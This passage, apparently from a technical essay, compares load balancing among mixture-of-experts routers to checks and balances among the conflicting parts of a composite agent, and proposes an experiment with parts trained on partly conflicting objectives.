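A composite agent's behaviour comes from several parts that may conflict. Balanced experts may look like a small working example of checks and balances among such parts. The routing papers don't make this argument, so what follows is inference from the mechanisms above.

Part of the comparison is right. A simple rule can prevent routing collapse even though no expert represents the rule or has a stake in it. Someone building an agent out of parts could likewise use a quota to stop one part's early advantage from becoming permanent.

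But a quota is different from a check. A court checks a legislature because it can examine a law and strike it down. Expert B has no mechanism for detecting or reducing A's growing influence. The assignment code sets how many tokens each expert processes, much as a chairman gives every committee member ten minutes to speak, even though one member may still decide every vote.

For the parts to check each other, at least one would need information about another's influence and some way to reduce it. By the law of requisite variety, that part would also need enough different responses to match the ways the other could gain too much influence. Equal shares wouldn't be necessary and could do harm if the parts have unequal work. In this respect, a capacity limit is a closer parallel than exact balance because it restricts only the largest shares.

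The experts also differ from the parts of a composite agent because, under any balancing rule, they are all trained on a single loss. An expert that loses influence has no interests that suffer, so stable loads are very weak evidence that parts with conflicting goals would stay in balance. A better experiment would train the parts on partly conflicting objectives, let each one observe the others' recent contributions, and then remove the balancing rule to see whether any part still limits the rest.
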